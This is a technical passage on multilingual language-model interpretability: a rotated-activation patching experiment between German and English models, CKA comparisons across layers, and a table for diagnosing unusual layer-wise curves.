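To test whether a model can use rotated activations, the researchers asked the German model for a country's capital and replaced its activation for the country with the English model's rotated activation for another country. The second country's capital became more probable in 85% of cases, compared with 98% when the replacement came from the German model itself and about 50% for random activations. The researchers call this flipping the prediction, but they count any case where the other capital gains probability, even if it doesn't become the top answer. Across five target languages,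 the rate ranged from 66 to 85%. For each language, they chose the starting layer for the patch that best separated the rotation from the controls.

Languages can therefore have similar arrangements of meaning without joint training. Joint training adds shared coordinates, so translations have nearby activations without any fitted rotation. For a new multilingual model, a CKA of 0.7 between English and French is weak evidence that the languages use the same computations, while high translation retrieval from raw activations is much better evidence.

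CKA between separately trained models also doesn't always peak in the middle layers. It was nearly flat across layers between the English and French Goldfish models. Between two English models from different families, it was high at both ends and lower in the middle, so a dip there can come from comparing two models rather than two languages.

### Diagnosing an unusual curve

A new curve may differ from the Llama results because of the measurement, the training data or a real difference in the model, so the simplest checks come first.

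| Unusual curve | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Same shape as a published curve, but one layer off | Different layer numbering | Confirm whether layer 0 is the lookup table, and whether the software records a layer's input or its output |
| Probe at chance at layer 0 and near 100% at layer 1 | Every text ends in the same token | Probe the average of all tokens |
| Probe near 100% at every layer | The score has reached its ceiling | Plot the Fisher ratio or a nearest-neighbour score |
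| Cosine above 0.9 through the whole middle | Extreme values, or activations that all point in similar directions | Leave out the first token and subtract the score for unrelated pairs |
| Lens favours the prompt's language in early layers, as *LinguaMap* found in Bloom | The lens may be repeating the token the model has just read | Count how often its top token equals the input token |
| Lens favours English in a French model, or Chinese in a Japanese one | Words or characters common to both languages | Use words that differ in spelling or characters, and read a sample of the tokens |
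| Output language appears very late, or only in some scripts | The tokeniser splits its words into many pieces | Compare words with the same number of tokens |
| Lens and Gaussian mixture name different languages at the same layer | They measure different properties of the activation | Report both, then use patching to see what the layer changes |
| No middle peak for one language | The model barely knows the language | Test French or Chinese, and compare the curve with reading-comprehension scores |
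| Alignment lower than in related models from an early layer onwards | Fine-tuning on one language | Measure the base model |
| Expert routing almost identical across languages in the first layers | The router uses only a few experts for every text | Count the experts in use at each layer |
| Expert routing for one language narrows sharply near the output | Too little training text in that language | Compare two halves of the English text to see how much difference is noise |
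| Language-specific neurons only in late layers | Many related languages in the sample | Repeat the count with one language per family |
| High, flat CKA but poor translation retrieval | Similar arrangement without common coordinates | Fit a rotation on some translations and test retrieval on others |
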